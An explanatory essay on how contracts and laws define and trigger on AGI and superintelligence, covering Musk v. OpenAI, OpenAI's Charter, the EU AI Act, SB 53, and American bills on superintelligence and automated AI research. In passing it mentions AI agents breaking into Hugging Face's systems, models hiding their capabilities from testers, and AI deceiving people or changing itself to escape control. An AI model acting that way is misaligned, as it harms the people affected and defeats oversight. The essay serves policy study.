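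Musk had a better argument about who was deciding, since a conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust a decision-maker. OpenAI's board had fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left. Musk claimed that the new board was too close to Microsoft to ever find that OpenAI had reached AGI. But OpenAI itself stood to gain from declaring AGI, and by 2025 Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too soon.

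OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024). Musk withdrew it that June, before the court ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI, and sued again in federal court in August. LawInc's *Musk vs. Altman* still listed the possibility that OpenAI's latest systems were AGI among the stakes of the second case. By the trial, however, the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a profit-making business.

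OpenAI used a looser definition of AGI in court than in its contract. In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", without saying at what. Taken literally, that would include a chess engine. The wording was probably shorthand, but it shows how easily the definition could change even in a legal document.

The jury trial began on 27 April 2026, the day OpenAI and Microsoft announced the end of their AGI clause. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information, and stopped both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. The jurors kept hearing about AGI because it was part of OpenAI's mission, but they didn't have to decide what AGI was.

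On 18 May, the nine advisory jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted their finding and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The time limit was three years. According to Daily Journal, Musk dated the breach to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, while OpenAI noted that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. The jury also cleared Microsoft, which Musk had accused of helping OpenAI, because of the time limit.

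Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026). Even if he wins, the courts will probably never rule on whether GPT-4 was AGI, because the claims at trial didn't depend on that question and Microsoft's licence no longer does.

### Why AGI made a poor trigger

The 2019 contract defined AGI, but OpenAI and Microsoft couldn't check whether a system outperformed people at most valuable work the way an inspector can check a house's roof, wiring and plumbing before the builder is paid. They first added a test of profits, then a panel of experts, and finally stopped trying to settle whether a system qualified.

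This history is only moderately strong evidence that the word AGI caused the trouble, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. In October 2025, OpenAI was restructuring as a for-profit company. By April 2026, it had made deals with Google and Amazon, and Foley writes that in the new agreement Microsoft seemed to officially approve what was already happening. The vague clause may have been useful in 2019, because it let the companies sign a deal without agreeing on when AGI would arrive.

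If a contract depended on aiming at AGI rather than achieving it, the two sides would still need to agree on what they meant by AGI, but neither would have to prove that it had arrived. Suppose an investor gave Harrow, the imaginary company that wants AGI, $500 million on condition that Harrow spend it trying to build AGI. The investor could check whether Harrow had hired people to work on lasting memory or had spent everything on a cheaper office assistant.

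### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This is meant to prevent a race in which nobody has time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI says it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

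To tell whether a rival has triggered the promise, a reader would need to know:

- which definition of AGI the rival has to meet
- whose forecast counts, and whether it gives the rival more than a 50% chance within two years
- whether OpenAI is itself as close to AGI, or closer
- who judges whether the rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious.

The forecast requires a rival to have a more than 50% chance of success within two years. If the chance is the same each year, it must be above about 29% a year, because 1 − 0.71² is about 0.5. A forecaster might give a laboratory that chance of matching an educated adult at most mental tasks, but a much smaller chance of outperforming people at most paid work.

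The phrase "before we do" is also ambiguous. Suppose forecasters give Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI a 70% chance. OpenAI should start helping Anthropic if the promise applies whenever a rival gets close and OpenAI hasn't yet built AGI, but it can keep competing if the promise applies only when the rival gets close first. On the second reading, Altman's prediction that OpenAI would have AGI internally by the end of 2026 would be a reason to keep competing.

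Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the safety-focused competitor in OpenAI's charter. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay arguing that Anthropic is such a competitor and that OpenAI should surrender the race to it. The promise depends on what a rival is close to building, so it could apply to Anthropic even though Anthropic avoids the term "AGI". Anthropic also came first in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index, but its grade for existential safety was poor. The index is therefore evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, but weaker evidence that it is careful enough. Nobody has published an agreed forecast that would settle whether the promise's other conditions are met.

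OpenAI kept the Charter when it restructured, but its April 2026 principles don't mention stepping aside for another project (Euronews, 2026). A rival would probably struggle to enforce the Charter's promise to do so, because it is a public statement that leaves the details to later agreements. Even Musk, a major early donor, couldn't seek remedies on the nonprofit's behalf because the judge ruled that he lacked standing, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026).

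OpenAI also has a strong interest in saying that the Charter's conditions haven't been met, whereas under the early Microsoft clause it could gain by declaring AGI too soon. OpenAI could lose its business if it recognised that a rival was close to AGI, so it might recognise this too late or not at all. An outside panel might help, but it would need an agreed definition of AGI, a forecast for each laboratory and a standard for safety.

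## Do laws regulate the aim, the model or its capabilities?

OpenAI and Microsoft stopped using AGI as a trigger in their contract, and most lawmakers have avoided the term altogether. The main European and American laws on advanced AI depend on how broad a model is and how much computation its developer used to train it. A company that wants AGI and one that only wants to sell office software therefore have the same duties if they train the same model and earn the same revenue. However, several American bills mention AGI or superintelligence, and under one of them, people could go to prison for building a superintelligent system.

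### Europe's test of breadth

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of products. The definition doesn't mention the developer's aim. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

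"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission suggested a threshold for training computation in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model probably counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), developers typically use about this much computation to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on a large amount of data.

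This category is much larger than the group of laboratories that say they want AGI. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above that threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The compute threshold is only a guide. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that under an earlier draft, a model above 10^22 FLOP would have been presumed general-purpose unless the developer showed otherwise. The final version calls the threshold "an indicative criterion". Another law firm, Freshfields, points out that a large model can be too narrow to qualify, while a smaller one can be broad enough.

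PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech. Such a model can produce text and may have taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, but it isn't general-purpose because it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks.

The Act also comes close to regulating capabilities. Developers have extra duties if their general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which mainly means that it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is a substitute for a test of capability, which nobody has yet agreed on. A developer can try to show that its model lacks these capabilities despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can extend the duties to a smaller model that has them.

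Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

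The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

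### The exception for research

Without the exception for research, a doctoral student might have to write a copyright policy before finding out whether an experimental model worked. Most research models never reach the public, and many are not capable enough to cause harm.

However, a laboratory can also use a very capable model for research, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post. The Act does require a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can happen before release. This gives officials some warning about a model intended for the market.

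It is less clear that regulators would get any warning about a model that isn't for sale. If Safe Superintelligence kept to its plan to sell nothing before it had built superintelligence, it could argue that everything it trained until then was research. It might therefore be the last major developer to come under the European rules, even though it has the most explicit aim.

### What does "designed for generality" mean?

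California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "foundation model" in the text reproduced by CounselStack as one that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if training it took more than 10^26 operations. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposed national law that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, repeats all three conditions and the same threshold.

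The word "designed" seems to make the developer's purpose relevant, but only the purpose of building a broad model, not that of reaching AGI. Deskhand, the imaginary company that only wants to sell office assistants, designs its model to write letters, analyse spreadsheets and fix code. Its rival Harrow designs an identical model as a step towards AGI. Both models are designed for generality of output, so the phrase doesn't distinguish between the companies. It resembles the design test without the required level of ability.

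A harder case is a company that trains a very large model on most of the internet and then says it designed the model only to answer complaints from airline passengers. If "designed" refers to what the managers intended, the company might escape the law just by claiming a narrow purpose. If it refers to the features the company built in, a court would look at the training data, the range of tasks the engineers tested and whether they tried to remove abilities the model didn't need for answering complaints.

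In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered a local rule on items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It took "designed" to refer to the objective features the manufacturer gave an item, not to what a shopkeeper or customer intended. The precedent concerns pipes, not software, so it doesn't settle the matter, but the same approach would make SB 53 much harder to avoid. The airline company, for example, would have trouble claiming that its model was designed only for complaints if it had also taught the model organic chemistry.

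SB 53 refers to intention more directly in its definition of a "frontier developer", which is someone who has trained or begun training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. A company that starts a training run planned to reach 3 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer on the first day. The definition depends on how much computing power the company intends to use, not on what it hopes to create. The FRONTIER Act omits the words "intends to use", so it is less certain that a developer would have duties early in a run.

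The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 lacked the phrase. It defined a frontier model as any AI model that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, so even a narrow model, such as a speech transcriber, would have counted if its training exceeded both thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

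Legal duties also depend on the size of the company. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The FRONTIER Act would require a published safety framework only from developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would also need an assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

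These limits protect small companies from paperwork they can't afford. But the FRONTIER Act requires a safety framework only from companies that meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a company that spent $8 billion on training and sold nothing would not have to publish one. Safe Superintelligence's plan closely matches this case. A law that used the spending test alone would cover such companies.

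### How the laws classify three models

The table applies these laws to two models of the same size and one that took at least a hundred times as much computation.

| Law | Speech transcriber, 10^24 FLOP | Chat model, 10^24 FLOP | Chat model, above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Not general-purpose, because it does one narrow set of tasks | General-purpose, with basic duties | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk |
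| California's SB 53 (in force) | Not covered | A foundation model, but too small to be a frontier model | Frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act (enacted) | Not covered | Too small | Frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Not covered | A foundation model, but too small to be a frontier model | Frontier model |

All four exclude the transcriber, the European rules because it is narrow and the American laws on size alone. If its developers retrained it with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the EU would still have no reason to call it general-purpose. California would have to decide whether transcription in 90 languages is "generality of output", which it probably is not.

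Neither the EU's rules nor the American laws depend on whether a developer is aiming at AGI. They differ mainly in how they treat smaller chat models. The EU regulates general-purpose models as a class and adds duties for the most capable, while the American laws cover only frontier models and so leave out most of the models that businesses use.

### A legal duty to study AGI

One American law, the *FY2026 NDAA* (2025), does use the term "artificial general intelligence". Section 1535 of this yearly defence act told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must prepare a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also study which technologies could lead to such systems and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. *Senate Bill 2604*,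 from July 2025, would have named the group the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

Congress didn't define AGI in the defence act. Lawfare suggests that people commonly understand it as AI that could automate most jobs that require human thinking. The committee could instead use the definition in OpenAI's Charter, one based on a cognitive profile, or one of its own, and its forecast of when AGI will arrive would depend on that choice.

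The missing definition matters most for the committee's duty to assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by America's adversaries. That duty raises a question about aims, nearly the same one that divides analysts of China. The committee will find that China is pursuing AGI on a huge scale if it counts any work on broad models, but will find much less if it requires an official plan for human-level systems.

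The English text has its own version of the Chinese translation problem. The committee must also plan for the Pentagon's use of "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence", a phrase that could cover an ordinary chatbot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) summarises the same duty as planning for "advanced AI and AGI". That may be what Congress meant, but "general purpose artificial intelligence" and "AGI" describe different things.

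Leaving AGI undefined does little harm in a law that only requires a study, because nobody can be fined as a result of the committee choosing a loose definition. The bigger risk is that the study will be superficial. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before its report is due. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed that the Pentagon had set up the committee.

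A penalty would need a firmer definition. The Institute for Law & AI explains that courts often give an undefined legal term its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". If that usage became common, a ban that didn't define "superintelligence" might appear to cover even simple AI tools such as spelling checkers.

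### Testing for superintelligence

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence but uses training compute to determine who has to comply. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Anyone who developed a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over its code, training data or weights on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and the fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

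The bill defines superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics: it can work autonomously for long stretches on broad objectives, it matches or exceeds people across most domains or tasks, and it may be able to change its own functions in ways that escape human control. The testers would help Congress judge whether a system could become superintelligent and would develop options for preventing or managing that, including nationalisation.

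S. 2938 sensibly separates entry to the programme from the judgement about superintelligence. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed 10^26 operations, so it knows whether it has to enter the programme. People who have tested the system make the harder judgement about superintelligence later, and it leads to advice instead of an automatic penalty. The bill's weakness is that it has no test of breadth, so a transcription model above the threshold would have to enter a programme meant for systems approaching human ability in virtually every field.

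### Would a ban on superintelligence also ban AGI?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a stronger measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and Senator Bernie Sanders quoted it in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

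Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then turned the idea into the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. The announcement came on the same day that Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Sanders' announcement mentioned the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

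Senator Sanders's bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

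These proposals set very different standards for superintelligence. The last column is about a system that matches people on most mental tasks but doesn't surpass them.

| Source | What counts as superintelligence | Would a merely human-level system count? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, September 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds people across most domains, works alone for long periods and may be able to escape control by changing itself | Only if it also has the other two characteristics |
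| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains, or could disempower humanity | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 23 September 2026 | AI that beats people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Only if it could destroy or disempower humanity |

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used the early wording, which would have banned AGI under almost any definition. Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues think current models have already reached human level across many subjects. Anyone who agreed with them could have concluded that the summary described products already on sale.

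The bill's wording raises the threshold, but it still comes close to banning AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it, and so to outlawing OpenAI's mission. The Charter's definition concerns valuable work, much of which is physical, so a system could meet one standard without meeting the other. But a system that met the Charter's definition would probably break the law.

"Most domains" can also give odd results, depending on which list of domains officials use. If they used the ten in the cognitive profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that beat people in six would count as superintelligent, even if it couldn't remember any conversation from the day before. If they used a list of a thousand jobs, the same system might fail nearly all of those that last longer than a day.

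The encyclopedia entry *Superintelligence ban* reports a broader version of this criticism from opponents of a ban, who argue that no precise threshold separates advanced AGI from superintelligence. This is a serious objection to a prison sentence but a weak one to regulation in general. A government can ban dangerous driving without listing every dangerous manoeuvre, and the new department could publish tests that developers could use to check whether the ban covers their work, though they would have to guess until it did.

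### "We are only improving our model"

Suppose the ban became law and Deskhand began to train a much better office assistant. Deskhand might tell the government that it has no interest in superintelligence and is only improving a general-purpose model. Whether that is a defence depends on whether the law punishes a result or an attempt.

If the offence is building superintelligence, Deskhand commits it when its assistant outperforms people in most domains, whatever the company said it was aiming to build. That stated aim might still matter at trial. American courts usually presume that a serious crime requires some guilty knowledge, so prosecutors might have to show that Deskhand's managers knew what their system could do. The managers would then have a reason to avoid finding out, unless the law also required them to test the system.

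If trying to build superintelligence is also an offence, prosecutors would need evidence of the company's plans. Harrow's budget and milestones would probably be enough to convict it. Deskhand could argue that it only foresaw superintelligence as a possible side effect, but that defence would be much weaker if success in the work it funds would almost certainly produce a banned system.

The bill gives the government two ways to avoid this argument. The pause applies at 10^25 operations, so Deskhand and Harrow would both have to stop large training runs, whatever they wanted the model for. Roll Call reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system. The plans would give officials evidence that outsiders rarely see, such as the abilities a company expects and the point at which it would stop. A company could lie in its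 plan, but that would mean lying to a federal agency.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. This would let officials act before a laboratory reached superintelligence, but the deception item is much too broad if read literally. GPT-4.5 could deceive people, since it passed the Turing test, and nobody thinks it was close to superintelligence.

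### Regulating the automation of AI research

Another approach is to regulate a particular activity. In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that eventually gained more than 1,300 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones. The signatories didn't have to agree whether the result would be AGI.

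Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a press release from Whitesides' office, the bill would direct a federal testing centre to track how well AI systems do AI research by themselves. The centre's evaluators would test frontier models for this ability before release and could ask companies for their own estimates of how much development work AI completes without human review.

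An activity is easier to observe than an aim. If Harrow's models design, run and interpret experiments overnight, it has automated part of its research, whatever it calls its goal. Deskhand would face the same questions if it did this to save on salaries. The approach also fits OpenAI's openly described plan for an automated AI researcher, which could matter a great deal even if nobody ever agreed that AGI had arrived.

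But it is hard to say when help becomes automation. Programmers have used software to write software for decades. Suppose Harrow's models propose 1,000 changes to its training code each week, and an engineer approves each one after looking at it for five seconds. Harrow could report that a human reviewed all of the AI's work, even though the review took less than an hour and a half a week. Evaluators would need to know how often the engineer rejected a change and whether she could have spotted a bad one.

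The Whitesides bill is also only a monitoring measure. The press release refers to laboratories that "partner with federal evaluators", so a company without such a partnership might have little to report. Monitoring is a reasonable start while nobody knows how fast the automation is progressing, but it would not slow anything down by itself.

### Evasion, over-reach and timing

A legal trigger can fail because developers find a way around it, because it covers harmless work or because it applies too late. The table gives the main criticism of each kind of trigger for each of these problems.

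| Trigger | Evasion | Over-reach | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's aim | A company can describe its goal in other words | It covers ambitious people with no chance of success | It can apply before training begins |
| The model's breadth | A company can present a broad model as a narrow product | It covers hundreds of ordinary models | In Europe, it mostly applies once the model is for sale |
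| Training computation | A company can train more efficiently or build on another company's model | It can cover large but narrow models | It can apply before training begins, but the right number changes |
| Capabilities | A company can test badly, or the model can hide what it can do | A vague list of dangerous abilities can cover current chatbots | Testers need a model that already exists |
| Automated AI research | A company can add a token human review | It covers students who let AI write their training code | It can apply while the work is happening |

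The criticism of regulating by aim is the most damaging. Officials could examine a company's budgets, internal targets and pre-development plans instead of relying on its statements, but they would need legal power to obtain these documents and staff who could understand them. Investigating the start-up that talks about AGI but whose product checks building permits would not justify that effort. A law based on aims would therefore need another trigger, such as the amount of computation, to decide whom to investigate.

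A company could not avoid the EU's breadth criterion by selling one general-purpose model as ten specialised products, because the definition applies to the model however the company markets it. The definition covers many models, but this is a limited concern because the basic duties consist mainly of documentation. Waiting until release to apply the duties is harder to justify if the most capable models spend months inside a laboratory first.

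Lawmakers have partly anticipated the ways around a computation limit. SB 53 adds later training to the original run, so a company that spent 7 × 10^25 operations on predicting text and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would exceed the limit with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. New York's legislature also tried to include some smaller models that developers train to imitate a frontier model. In Europe, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. A company could use 9 × 10^23 FLOP to make an open model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP much better at hacking and still be below that threshold. But the one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a large change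 in capability made the company responsible.

The bigger problem is that any fixed number goes out of date. The Institute for Law & AI calls it "governance misspecification" when a law uses a convenient term to stand for a danger and the term later stops matching the danger. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A dangerous model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in three years, well below California's limit.

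The FRONTIER Act would handle this badly. It would require the responsible official to set a threshold that covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account, but would only let the official raise it. If dangerous models became cheaper to train, the official could not lower the threshold to cover them without a new act of Congress. Raising the threshold does solve the opposite problem, in which cheap chips push harmless models over it. A power to move it in either direction would solve both problems. S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose any new definition, though Congress would have to approve it.

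Capability tests avoid this drift because they measure something much closer to the danger. A small model that can attack a power grid is dangerous however few operations it took to train. Testers may miss an ability, so a pass is weaker evidence than a fail. Developers can reduce the delay by testing models before staff use them, as OpenAI has begun to do. But a government can't require tests from everyone who trains a model, so it still needs an easy way to decide whom to test.

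Officials could use a modest computation threshold to decide which developers must submit to testing, then use the results to decide which safeguards those developers need. Computation is useful for this because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it begins, and officials can check the figure against chips and electricity bills. A separate rule on automated AI research would cover a laboratory that used little computation for any one model but let its systems make rapid improvements without people checking them. None of these rules would require an official to decide whether a laboratory was aiming at AGI.
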